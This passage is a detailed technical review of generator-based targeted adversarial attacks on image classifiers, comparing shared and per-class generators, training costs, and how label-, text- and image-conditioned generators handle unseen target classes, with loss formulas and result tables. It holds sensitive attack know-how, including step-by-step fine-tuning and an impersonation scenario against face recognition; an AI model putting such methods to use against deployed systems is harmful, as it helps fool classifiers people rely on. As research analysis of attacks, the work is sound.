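cost = (1/K) · Σ_c [ S(G_c, c) − S(G, c) ]

Here K is the number of target classes, G_c is the generator trained only for class c, G is the shared generator, and S is the targeted success rate for class c on the victim models. G could even outperform the single-class generators if training on several classes helps the network learn features that are useful for all of them, as Han and colleagues conjectured about MAN.

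The difference between a shared generator and per-class generators measures the effect of sharing alone only if both approaches use the same architecture, loss, training images and total training time. Training time is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose there are eight classes and enough computing time for 80 passes over the training images. The shared generator gets all 80 passes, and each per-class generator gets ten. The shared generator picks its targets at random, so each class gets about ten passes' worth of examples either way. If each per-class generator trained for 80 passes instead, it would see eight times as many examples of its class, and its lead might come only from the longer training.

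A fair comparison must also use the same target classes. Naseer and colleagues trained separate generators for ten classes and then for 100, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Averaged over the same four victim models, their method TTP fell from 79.7% on the ten classes to 74.3% on the 100, and the older per-class method CD-AP fell from 69.4% to 55.7%. Each class had its own generator, so the drop presumably comes from harder targets. Han and colleagues' comparison of MAN with one target and with 1,000 doesn't match the target classes either.

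None of the published comparisons holds everything fixed, and some come much closer than others.

### C-GSP against eight CD-AP generators

Yang and colleagues trained one CD-AP generator for each of the eight standard targets and compared them with a single C-GSP generator. The shared generator did better on all six victim models with both surrogates. It averaged 51.1% against 45.1% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and 47.0% against 40.7% with ResNet-152. Taken at face value, these results suggest that sharing one generator across targets raises the average by about 6 points.

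The disputed figures for C-GSP could overturn this. With the lower rates that Fang and colleagues list for Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, C-GSP averages 42.7% and 40.5%, slightly below CD-AP in both cases. But C-GSP is probably the better attack, because it leads by 5.1 and 7.9 points on the four victim models where the two papers agree.

C-GSP's lead over CD-AP doesn't mean that sharing one generator across classes helps. Both methods use the same basic network, but Yang and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to C-GSP's tanh limit and its smoothing during training, both of which a per-class generator could also use. The losses may differ too, since Naseer and colleagues describe CD-AP's as a "relativistic" form of cross-entropy, while C-GSP uses the ordinary form.

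Results on three adversarially trained classifiers show how much such details matter. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averages 36.4% on them, while CD-AP averages 1.6%, or 5.1% if the attacker smooths CD-AP's perturbations after training. Serving eight classes instead of one seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The obvious control is a per-class generator trained with tanh and smoothing. Yang and colleagues tried both changes on single-target generators, but they don't report how the improved versions compare with the shared one on the eight classes. They also trained C-GSP on just one of the eight, "sea lion". That run used everyday scenes from MS-COCO and a perturbation budget of 10, whereas the shared generator used ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

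### The choice of per-class baseline

CD-AP is one of several per-class methods, which differ a great deal. The table gives average targeted success rates, in percent, for the eight standard targets and the usual six victim models. GAP is an early per-class generator, and DGTA-PI is Feng's method from 2023. Yang and colleagues use DenseNet-201 as the DenseNet victim, while Fang and colleagues list it as DenseNet-121.

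| Method | Networks for eight classes | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 8 | 36.2 | 35.1 |
| CD-AP | 8 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| TTP, according to Yang and colleagues | 8 | 46.0 | – |
| TTP, according to Fang and colleagues | 8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| DGTA-PI | 8 | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| C-GSP, original figures | 1 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8 | 58.4 |

This table can support almost any conclusion about sharing a generator across classes. CGNC beats CD-AP by 7.7 and 17.7 points, matches DGTA-PI from Inception-v3, and trails it by 7.0 points from ResNet-152. The two teams' figures for TTP from Inception-v3 differ by 15 points, more than most of the gaps between shared and per-class generators.

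For an attacker who wants the best available tool, the relevant comparison is with DGTA-PI. By 2024, a shared generator scored about 0 to 7 points lower. The gap is similar on six robustly trained classifiers attacked from ResNet-152, where CGNC averages 51.1%, behind DGTA-PI (53.9%) but ahead of TTP (49.4%), GAP (37.4%) and CD-AP (34.6%).

### Shared generators against TTP

TTP is the per-class baseline in most later work. It trains each generator on 50,000 ordinary photographs and 1,300 pictures of the target class. Its loss matches the surrogate's outputs for the two sets, including outputs for perturbed photographs that have been randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured. The loss also compares how similar the outputs within a batch are to one another.

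Unlike TTP, C-GSP uses neither the altered copies nor the target pictures. In Naseer and colleagues' tests of transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, adding the altered copies raised TTP's average over ten classes from 63.5% to 78.8%. That 15-point gain exceeds TTP's 12.5-point lead over C-GSP in Zeng and colleagues' test, so the lead could easily have nothing to do with sharing one generator across classes.

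Sun and colleagues compared TTP with GAKer, their shared generator trained on 200 classes. Training 200 TTP generators would have taken too many resources, so they picked ten of the 200 classes at random, trained a TTP generator for each, and tested GAKer on the same ten. Their published averages include the white-box result on the surrogate, but the last two columns cover only the seven victims. All rates are in percent.

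| Surrogate | TTP, with white-box | GAKer, with white-box | TTP, victims only | GAKer, victims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 52.9 | 60.7 |
| VGG-19 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 15.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

GAKer wins on six of the seven victims with ResNet-50 but loses on all seven with VGG-19. This pattern would be strange if sharing one generator across classes caused the losses, because GAKer covers the same 200 classes in every comparison.

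A more likely cause is that TTP's loss happens to suit VGG-19. In Naseer and colleagues' tests with a version of VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP averaged 37.9% over four victims and CD-AP averaged 11.6%. Both methods train one network per class, yet the gap between them is twice the gap between TTP and GAKer.

The comparison also puts GAKer at a much greater disadvantage than is apparent. According to Sun and colleagues' timings, training the ten TTP generators took about as much computing time as training the one GAKer generator, which covered 200 classes. GAKer still did better with ResNet-50. A fairer test of the shared design would have been to train a GAKer generator on just these ten classes for the same length of time.

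The same experiment allows a rougher comparison with ESMA, the generator that aims at easy samples. Sun and colleagues report ESMA's rates only for all 200 classes, but GAKer's results on both sets show roughly how much easier the ten classes are. GAKer's average rate over the victims is 7.4 points higher on the ten classes with ResNet-50, 9.7 points higher with DenseNet-121, and about the same with VGG-19. If ESMA's rates rose by the same amounts, they would be about 64% with ResNet-50, 34% with DenseNet-121 and 16% with VGG-19, compared with 53%, 60% and 28% for TTP. ESMA would then be 11 points above TTP with ResNet-50 but 26 points below it with DenseNet-121. With that surrogate, the two shared generators, ESMA and GAKer, differ by about 20 points, far more than GAKer and TTP do.

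### Specialising a shared generator

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from CGNC, because Fang and colleagues turned their shared generator into eight per-class ones. The architecture, the cross-entropy loss, the training photographs and the target classes all stay the same. For "barometer", the procedure, called masked fine-tuning, works like this:

1. Start from the trained eight-target generator.
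2. Fix the text input to "a photo of a barometer".
3. Train for five more passes over ImageNet, with "barometer" as the target for every photograph.
4. During this training, set random patches of each perturbation to zero before the surrogate sees the result, with a mask ratio of 0.2.

The attacker then goes back to the eight-target generator and repeats the procedure for "fig" and each remaining class, ending up with eight networks. Fang and colleagues also ran the procedure without step 4. The table gives the success rate for each class in percent, averaged over the six victims.

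| Target class | Shared, Inception-v3 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with masking | Shared, ResNet-152 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 64.3 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Barometer | 46.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 63.3 |
| Swing | 47.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| Pickelhaube | 38.8 | 48.3 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 56.5 |
| Fig | 60.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 60.6 | 70.8 | 78.4 |
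| Combination lock | 52.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| Hand-held computer | 51.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Rock python | 61.6 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| Average | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 |

The full procedure adds 17.2 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 10.4 with ResNet-152. On the surrogates themselves it adds less than 3 points, so the shared generator falls short mainly in transfer to other models.

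The gain varies widely by class. With Inception-v3 as the source model, "swing" gains 34 points and "hand-held computer" loses 2. Because there are only eight classes, a different choice of targets could noticeably change the average gain. Treating the eight as a random sample gives the average a standard error of about 4 points for Inception-v3 and 2 for ResNet-152.

It would be a mistake to read 17.2 and 10.4 as the cost of sharing, for three reasons.

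Masking is the most obvious factor, accounting for 9.5 of the 17.2 points and 6.5 of the 10.4. It doesn't require a single target, so a shared generator can train with it just as well.

The fine-tuned networks also had more training. The eight specialised networks took 50 passes over ImageNet in total, and the shared one took ten. The missing control is a shared generator trained for 40 more passes, with masking, on all eight classes. Any lead the specialised networks kept over that generator would be a much better measure of what is lost by sharing.

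The last reason is that the specialised networks started from weights already trained on all eight classes. If that start helped, a generator trained on one class from scratch would do worse than these networks, and the loss from sharing would be smaller than the table suggests. If it left them stuck with a poor compromise, the loss would be larger. Fang and colleagues report no CGNC generator trained on one class from scratch.

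### Masking without specialising

TGAF, the generator that takes a diffusion latent as its target code, provides part of the missing control because it trains with masking on all eight targets together. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, this single network averages 68.9% from Inception-v3 and 64.3% from ResNet-152, compared with 70.0% and 68.8% for the eight specialised CGNC networks. Most of the apparent loss from sharing one network disappears with Inception-v3, and somewhat more than half of it with ResNet-152.

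TGAF also uses a different target code and combines it with the photograph differently, so masking can't account for all of the improvement. Its ablation gives a better estimate of masking's contribution, which is 4.3 points from ResNet-152. If masking helped a shared CGNC generator by the same amount, about 6 of the 10.4 points would remain, some of which would have to come from the extra training. The loss from sharing a generator among eight classes would then be in the low single digits, but this estimate applies a number measured on one architecture to another. The TGAF experiments include no unmasked run from Inception-v3, so the same estimate can't be made for that model.

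Chen and colleagues' Dual-Flow supports the same conclusion, because its shared generator outperforms CGNC with a separate network for each class. With eight targets, then, using a better generator helps more than using a separate one for each class. Nobody appears to have run even the fine-tuning comparison with 200 targets, where sharing should reduce performance more.

### Training and storage

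The case for accepting some loss is the price of avoiding it. Sun and colleagues estimated how long each method would take to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a single RTX 4090-class graphics card:

| Method | Training assumed | Hours for 1,000 classes | Hours to train on 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 1,000 networks at 13.1 hours each | 13,100 | 2,620 |
| ESMA | 5 networks, 20 passes of 6.8 hours | 680 | 136 |
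| C-GSP | 5 networks, 20 passes of 3.7 hours | 370 | 74 |
| GAKer | 1 network, 20 passes of 6.6 hours | 132 | 132 |

The estimate assumes that the classes arrive in five groups of 200. C-GSP and ESMA need a new generator for each group, while GAKer trains on the first group and then attacks the other 800 classes without further training. GAKer's advantage comes from skipping that training, and the comparison is generous because GAKer succeeds much less often on classes it hasn't trained on. If it had to train on every group, it would need 660 hours, about as many as ESMA and nearly twice as many as C-GSP.

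The last column is the fairer comparison, since every method there trains on all the classes it targets. TTP takes roughly 20 to 35 times as long to train as the shared generators. It scores 12 points higher than GAKer with VGG-19 and 5 points higher with DenseNet-121, but 8 points lower with ResNet-50. For 200 classes, these results don't justify the extra training time. For five classes or fewer, TTP takes less time to train than any of the 200-class generators, although a shared generator for so few classes could presumably train for less time too.

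Masked fine-tuning falls between using one shared generator and training one per class. Fang and colleagues say that it saves more than 100 training epochs, or passes over the training images, for eight classes. This matches a comparison of 160 epochs for eight per-class generators, at 20 each, with 50 for CGNC. But the work in an epoch depends on the size of the training set. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on 50,000 photographs, so 160 of their epochs cover about 8 million images, while CGNC's 50 passes over the full ImageNet training set cover about 60 million. Fine-tuning therefore saves work only if the per-class generators also train on the full set. Either way, the training it requires grows with the number of classes, and 1,000 classes would need 5,000 extra passes over ImageNet.

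Per-class methods can also need more data. TTP requires images of each target class, which an attacker may not have for an unusual target. C-GSP, CD-AP and CGNC don't require target-class images.

Storage grows with the number of networks. A generator the size of MAN, with about 10 million parameters, takes around 40 megabytes at the usual four bytes per parameter. One for each ImageNet class would take 40 gigabytes, compared with 0.8 gigabytes for the 20 generators that C-GSP uses. Storing 40 gigabytes is inconvenient but manageable, so training time is the main constraint. Yang and colleagues measured the same time per image for C-GSP and CD-AP, so sharing a generator between classes doesn't slow down the attack itself.

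Shared generators are also getting faster to train. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) reports that its generator, CD-MTA, which like GAKer takes an example image as input, trains about three times faster than earlier methods. This may be partly because its loss compares images at an intermediate layer of the surrogate, so a training step can skip the later layers.

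## What counts as an unseen class, and why labels and text fail on it

Even a fast shared generator needs retraining for every new class unless it works for classes that were never targets in its training. Papers call such classes "unseen" or "unknown", but they use these words for settings that differ greatly in difficulty.

### Three levels of "unseen"

The levels differ in how much the attacker has to go on:

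- The class is new to the generator, but the surrogate learned it. An example is "viaduct", if the generator trained on 200 other ImageNet classes and the surrogate on all 1,000.
- The class is new to the surrogate too. The surrogate has no output for it, so the attacker can't train a generator to raise its score.
- The class comes from another dataset, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's label set. The attacker then can't choose a surrogate or training targets to suit the victim.

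Even at the last level, the attacker must know something about the target class. Gonçalves and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an impostor has no list of the people enrolled in the system but knows whom to impersonate and can get a picture of that person.

Generators that use a pretrained encoder raise a separate question, which is whether the encoder's own training data included the class. The answer can differ from the answers for the generator and the surrogate, as these cases show for an ImageNet surrogate:

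| Target class | Target in the generator's training? | Class in the surrogate's training? | In CLIP's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Viaduct", as one of 200 known classes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| "Viaduct", as one of the other 800 | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Painted bunting | No | No | Almost certainly |
| An employee enrolled in a company's face-recognition system | No | No | Probably not |

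ImageNet has a class for the indigo bunting but none for its relative the painted bunting, a North American songbird. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, but they number about 400 million captioned pictures and very probably include some of this bird. A text-conditioned generator that hits "painted bunting" would therefore have reached a class that is new to the generator and the surrogate, but not to the attack as a whole. Attackers also differ in whether they know the victim's label set, and the problem is easier for one who has a bird classifier's species list.

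Some classes that seem unseen overlap with what the surrogate has already learned. "Dog" is not an ImageNet label, but a surrogate trained on ImageNet has learned more than 110 dog breeds. "Carousel" is a class in both ImageNet and Places365, a collection of labelled scenes, so a victim trained on Places365 can have a class that the surrogate has already learned. "Cross-domain" is also a misleading term. In the cross-domain tests of Fang and colleagues, the generator trains on everyday scenes or comics, but its eight targets are still known classes, which the surrogate learned from ImageNet. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage.

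An attack can sometimes reach a class that the surrogate wasn't trained on by aiming for a related class that it was trained on, but not reliably. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, tested this with an iterative attack. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and trained the surrogates on 15 of these and the victims on the other 15. When they ran ordinary pictures from the surrogates' classes through the victims, the victims tended to label lizards as snakes. So to produce "snake", the attack pushed images towards "lizard" on the surrogates. This worked 56.5% of the time, averaged over six victims. Aiming for "large vehicle" by way of "boat" worked only 2.1% of the time, although the victims also tended to confuse those two.

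The main test of class-conditional generators, which uses Sun and colleagues' 800 unseen ImageNet classes, is easier than this because the surrogate has learned all 800. Generators conditioned on labels or text still fail on it.

### Why a one-hot code can't work

In C-GSP, the target label first passes through a layer that multiplies the one-hot vector x by a weight matrix W, giving h = Wx. The gradient of the loss L for each weight is

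∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂h_i) · x_j

If class j is never a target, x_j is 0 in every training step, so the gradient for column j is always 0 and the column keeps its random initial values.

Suppose the code has three positions, for "red fox", "viaduct" and "barometer", and the layer has two outputs. Only "red fox" and "viaduct" are targets in training, and the learning rate is 1. In the first step the target is "red fox" and the gradient for h is (−0.5, 0.4). In the second step the target is "viaduct" and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The last row gives illustrative values for the end of training.

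| Column of W | Red fox | Viaduct | Barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0.1, −0.2) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| After the red fox step | (0.6, −0.6) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| After the viaduct step | (0.6, −0.6) | (−0.7, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| After all training | (2.0, −1.0) | (−1.5, 1.0) | (0.2, 0.1) |

If the attacker asks for "barometer", the rest of the network receives (0.2, 0.1). This happens to equal 0.7 times the red fox column plus 0.8 times the viaduct column, so a linear layer that follows would treat a barometer as a blend of fox and viaduct. The code has no connection with barometers, and different starting values would have given a different blend.

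The same reasoning limits the success rate on unseen classes. With 200 known classes, the columns for the other 800 keep their initial random values, all drawn from the same distribution, and swapping the labels of any two unseen classes would leave training unchanged. Averaged over many random starts, the generator can therefore do no better on these classes than if their labels were shuffled. Its expected success rate is at most 1/800, or 0.125%, and reaches that only if the classifier assigns every perturbed image to one of the 800 classes.

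Sun and colleagues found that C-GSP, trained with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, had a targeted success rate on that model of 87.06% for known classes and 0.05% for unseen ones. They argue, correctly, that one-hot labels contain no visual information, so the generator memorises the features of its training classes. A more basic problem is that nothing in the label identifies which object an unused position stands for, so even a generator that had learned a perfect general method for drawing objects could not reliably draw the right one.

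An attacker could freeze the network and train only the missing column, which should take little compute, but "barometer" would then be a known class. Alternatively, the attacker could compute a code for a class without training the generator on that class. ESMA's embeddings might qualify, because a separate stage derives them from the surrogate's outputs and could cover all 1,000 classes. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Gonçalves and colleagues tested ESMA on unseen classes.

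### Why text should do better

CLIP's text encoder produces features for any class name, so CGNC at least receives a meaningful code for a class it never trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues expected this to help with unseen classes. The argument needs three premises:

1. Classes that look alike have nearby text features.
2. The generator learns a smooth map from text features to perturbation patterns, so nearby features give similar patterns.
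3. Training on 200 classes is enough to learn this map.

If all three hold, a generator trained on "red fox" and many other animals should produce roughly the right pattern for "grey fox".

The first premise is plausible given CLIP's training, but text features may reflect more than appearance. For example, a barber's chair and a barbershop are related but don't look much alike.

The second has some support from CGNC's design, because the spectral normalisation in its purifier keeps nearby codes fairly close together. The training loss does not encourage smoothness, though, because it measures success only at the codes of the chosen targets. The generator can therefore learn each code separately and behave arbitrarily between them.

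There are simply not many examples for learning the map. CLIP's features have 512 dimensions, and 200 classes can span at most 200 of them. Under plain gradient descent, a layer that receives these features directly changes its response only within that span. Suppose the codes all have length 1, and the code for "grey fox" has a similarity of 0.9 to "red fox" and 0 to every other known class. It then consists of 0.9 times the red fox code plus 0.44 times a direction that never occurred in training:

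W · (grey fox) = 0.9 · W · (red fox) + 0.44 · W · (new direction)

The layer's response to the new direction still comes from its random initial weights. This is only approximately true with real optimisers and CGNC's normalisation, but the one-hot code is clearly the extreme case, because a new class's code shares nothing with the codes used in training.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. Even if all three premises hold, similar features only guarantee similar patterns, and a pattern similar to the one for red fox will probably make the classifier output "red fox". A targeted attack needs the output to be exactly "grey fox", so the generator must also produce whatever distinguishes the two animals. That information lies in the part of the code that training didn't cover.

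Choosing dissimilar known classes probably makes the problem worse, because it most likely leaves the majority of the dog breeds among the 800 unseen classes. The generator then has to tell apart dozens of breeds after training on only a few.

### The test on 800 classes

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained CGNC on Sun and colleagues' 200 known classes and tested it on the other 800. The table gives targeted success rates in percent. The averages cover the eight other classifiers in the test, two of which are transformers.

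| Surrogate | C-GSP, on the surrogate | C-GSP, victims | CGNC, on the surrogate | CGNC, victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.45 | 1.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.70 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.80 | 1.00 |

C-GSP's success rate is at or below the chance level, which is 0.125% if all predictions fall among the 800 unseen classes and 0.1% if they spread evenly over all 1,000. CGNC's 2.45% is too low to be useful as an attack on these classes, but it is about 20 times the chance level, so the text gives the generator some information about classes outside the training set. Guessing at random among about 41 classes that include the target would have the same success rate. One would expect roughly this result if the text "grey fox" gave the generator little more information than that the target is a furry animal. The average could also hide big differences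 between classes. If the attack always succeeded on 20 of the 800 classes and never on the rest, the average would be 2.5%.

Gonçalves and colleagues don't report how well the retrained CGNC did on its 200 known classes, which is a serious gap in the test. If it did badly there too, its low rates on unseen classes would be weak evidence that text features don't generalise.

The training may well have been too short. Gonçalves and colleagues state that each epoch used 65,000 images, 325 for each known class, so ten epochs would give each target about 3,250 examples. Fang and colleagues would have used roughly 60,000 per target if they kept their usual ten passes over ImageNet for 200 targets. Their results fall sharply when they use only a quarter of the training images.

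But the reported training times don't fit this description. An epoch took about 27.7 hours for CGNC and 1.45 hours for CD-MTA, Gonçalves and colleagues' own generator. CGNC's epoch was 19 times as long, which is close to the ratio between the full ImageNet training set and 65,000 images. CGNC may have trained on far more images than the description suggests, in which case short training is a much weaker explanation for its poor results.

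If CGNC did learn its known classes, at least one of the three premises must be false or too weak for the attack to work. The problem is most likely the map from text to patterns. GAKer trained on the same 200 classes and reached 41.69% on the surrogate for unseen ones, using features that ResNet-50 computes from a picture of the target. So 200 classes can be enough for some target codes. They may still be too few for text, because GAKer's code comes from the network it attacks, while CGNC has to learn how CLIP's features relate to the surrogate's. The number of classes also matters for GAKer, which Sun and colleagues found did poorly on unseen classes after training on only 10 or 50.

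The premise about nearby text features remains untested, though testing it would only require comparing the similarities between class names in CLIP with those between the same classes in the surrogate. To test the third premise, one could train CGNC on 200, 400 and 800 classes, with equal training per class, and evaluate each model on the same held-out classes.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, who developed TGAF, argue that one-dimensional target codes lose fine visual detail and make generators overfit to features specific to one model. Neither point explains the failure on unseen classes very well. GAKer also uses a one-dimensional code, and it works far better on unseen classes. Overfitting to the surrogate should hurt transfer to other models, but CGNC already fails on the surrogate.

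### Do the failed attacks fall back on known classes?

Gonçalves and colleagues suspected that the generators had overfitted to their training classes and were producing perturbations for those classes instead of the requested ones. To check, they made 40,000 adversarial images with each method, using only the 800 unseen classes as targets. Among the images that victim models misclassified, they counted how many were assigned to one of the 200 training classes. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer. It was about 20% for random noise, which is also the share expected if errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

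They conclude that CGNC and GAKer ignored the unfamiliar target and assigned images to known classes instead. The gap is probably too large to be a sampling accident, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. A generator that always fell back on known classes would score close to 100%. Suppose instead that it does so for a share m of the misclassified images, and that the rest behave as they would under noise:

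m + (1 − m) · 0.20 = 0.30

This gives m = 0.125, or one image in eight. CGNC misses the requested class on about 99% of images, so falling back on known classes can't be the main reason for these misses.

An image being classified as a known class doesn't show that the generator didn't use the target either. If the attacker requests "grey fox" and the victim model classifies the image as "red fox", the image counts towards the 30%, though the generator clearly used the text to some extent. Gonçalves and colleagues don't report whether the predicted class changes sensibly with the requested one, which is what matters.

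Random noise is also a doubtful baseline because it contains no object-like patterns, while the generators' perturbations usually contain some. The known classes are unusually distinctive, so they may be easier to trigger by accident, even for a generator that never trained on them. A better control would be a second generator trained on a different 200 classes. If the extra errors moved to the new set, training would be the cause.

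The share also depends on what counts as misclassified. If every image that lost its original label counts, the share includes successful attacks, which always land in unseen classes. A method that succeeds more often then automatically gets a lower share. This could partly explain why CD-MTA, which hits unseen classes much more often, scores about the same as random noise.

Above all, the measure doesn't track success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, GAKer hits the requested unseen class 23.8% of the time and CGNC only 2.1%, yet both send about 30% of their misclassified images to known classes. A large gap between CGNC's success on known and unseen classes after the same training run would be stronger evidence of overfitting, but the figure for known classes is missing.

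## Generators conditioned on an example image

Two newer generators, GAKer and CD-MTA, use a picture of the target class as the target code. To make a classifier label a photograph of a red fox as "viaduct", the attacker gives the generator that photograph and a picture of a viaduct.

A label-conditioned generator has to memorise a pattern for each class. A generator conditioned on an example image can instead learn one general procedure for finding the example's features and writing them into the source image as a small perturbation. Because the procedure is the same for every class, it may also work for a class that was never a target in training.

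The attacker needs a suitable picture of the target class but doesn't have to name the class. Different pictures of the same class, such as viaducts, produce different perturbations. The attack succeeds if the victim model outputs the class of the target picture, so a blurred or cluttered picture can make the attack fail even if the generator copies its features well.

### GAKer takes its features from the surrogate

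Sun and colleagues use the surrogate itself to read the target picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack works as follows:

1. ResNet-50, without its final classification layer, turns the viaduct picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Each number is the average strength of one feature over the whole picture.
2. A small network of two linear layers transforms this vector.
3. A U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, processes the fox photograph. At each of its residual blocks, another small layer adjusts the length of the target vector to match the block's channels, and the block combines the result with the photograph's features.
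4. Clipping brings the output to within ε of the photograph.

Training updates only the U-Net and the small layers, while the surrogate stays frozen. ESMA injects its target code in the same places but uses a single code for each target class.

The training loss has two parts:

L = D( Φ(x*), Φ(x_t) ) + α · D( Φ(x* − x), Φ(x_t) )

D(a, b) = 1 − a·b / ( ‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂ )

Here x is the photograph, x* the perturbed photograph, x_t the target picture and Φ the surrogate without its last layer. D is the cosine distance, which is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The first part brings the features of the perturbed photograph close to those of the target picture. The second does the same for the perturbation alone, so GAKer trains for a property that Yang and colleagues tested for in C-GSP only after training. Sun and colleagues tried five values of α from 0 to 1 and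 chose 0.5.

The loss never mentions a class, yet it can still lead to the right label. The surrogate's last layer gives class c the score w_c · f + b_c, where f is the feature vector, w_c the weight vector of the class and b_c a constant. If the perturbed photograph's features point exactly the same way as the target's, they equal k · Φ(x_t) for some positive k, and the score becomes

k · ( w_c · Φ(x_t) ) + b_c

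Apart from the effect of the constants, the surrogate ranks the classes in the same order for the perturbed fox as for the viaduct picture. If it classifies that picture as a viaduct, it will probably classify the perturbed fox as one too.

### CD-MTA also copies the layout

GAKer's vector records which features the target picture contains but not where they are. CD-MTA, the generator of Gonçalves and colleagues, keeps their positions.

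Suppose one feature detects arches, and a 2 × 2 grid records how strongly it appears in each quarter of an image:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perturbed photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The averages are equal, so a loss on pooled features, like GAKer's, treats the two images as identical in this respect. A loss that compares them position by position gives a cosine distance of 1, because the arch is in the wrong corner.

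A spatial loss gives the generator much more detailed guidance than a loss on the pooled vector, though matching features at each position might seem unnecessarily restrictive, since a classifier should recognise a viaduct in any corner. At the stage of ResNet-50 where feature maps measure 14 × 14, the spatial loss compares 1,024 channels at 196 positions, or about 200,000 numbers, while the pooled vector has 2,048. It also preserves the arrangement of parts, such as pillars under arches. One disadvantage is that the generator has to copy the background too.

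Gonçalves and colleagues note that comparing features with a single target image usually works badly, because objects appear in different places in different images. For CD-MTA's loss to work, the generator must have information about the layout of the particular image its output will be compared with.

CD-MTA supplies this layout in two stages. First, a single encoder, trained as part of the generator, turns both the photograph and the target picture into feature maps of 256 × 56 × 56. Then a module injects the target's map into the photograph's with a technique called SPADE normalisation:

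output = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here z is one of the photograph's features at one position, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all channels at that position. Convolutions compute γ and β from the target's feature map, with separate values for each channel and position. If z = 6, μ = 4 and σ = 2, the normalised feature is 1. With γ = 0.1 and β = 3, the output is 3.1, nearly all of which comes from the target. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the output is the photograph's normalised feature, unchanged. The generator can therefore replace the photograph's features in some places and keep them in others.

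AdaIN, a related technique, uses one γ and one β per channel for the whole image. Gonçalves and colleagues chose SPADE because it preserves spatial information, but they do not report testing it against AdaIN.

After several rounds of injection, a decoder produces the perturbation. Smoothing and clipping follow, and training minimises

L = 10 · D( Φ₁₄(x*), Φ₁₄(x_t) ) + D( E(x*), E(x_t) )

where Φ₁₄ gives the surrogate's 14 × 14 feature maps and E is the generator's own encoder. The second part is the feature reconstruction loss. It rewards perturbations from which the encoder can recover the target's features, and is meant to make the generator less dependent on the surrogate. This part updates the rest of the generator but not the encoder. When it did update the encoder, the encoder failed to learn to extract features from target images, perhaps because giving every image the same features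 would have made this part of the loss zero.

The reconstruction loss contributes little on average. Removing it lowers CD-MTA's average success rate over eight victim models by 2.1 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1.8 with VGG-19 and 0.2 with DenseNet-121. The largest effect is on DeiT, a transformer, where the loss raises the success rate from 7.9% to 15.1% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Without the loss on the surrogate's features, the attack almost always fails, with no success rate above 0.8%.

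### Results on the 800 unseen classes

The table gives targeted success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. Both generators trained on the same 200 known classes. A dash marks a model that Sun and colleagues did not test.

| Model under test | GAKer, known classes | GAKer, unseen classes | CD-MTA, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 96.6 | 41.7 | 63.3 |
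| ResNet-152 | 83.4 | 23.1 | 56.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| VGG-19 | 82.2 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| EfficientNet | – | 13.4 | 48.2 |
| GoogLeNet | – | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| ViT | 20.8 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| DeiT | 50.3 | 5.0 | 15.1 |

(The running text of the GAKer paper gives 41.69% as the rate on VGG-19, but the paper's table lists it under ResNet-50.)

Both methods work on classes that were never targets in training. On the same surrogate, C-GSP, which is conditioned on labels, and CGNC, which is conditioned on text, reach success rates of only 0.05% and 2.45% for such classes. But GAKer's success rate falls by more than half on the surrogate when the class is unseen, and by about 70% on DenseNet-121. The larger drop on DenseNet-121 shows that its perturbations for unseen classes also transfer less well.

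GAKer's success rate varies widely between unseen classes. Sun and colleagues state that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rate is above 50% for most unseen classes, but some classes are very hard to attack. Since the overall rate on the surrogate is only 41.7%, the remaining classes must average about a third or less.

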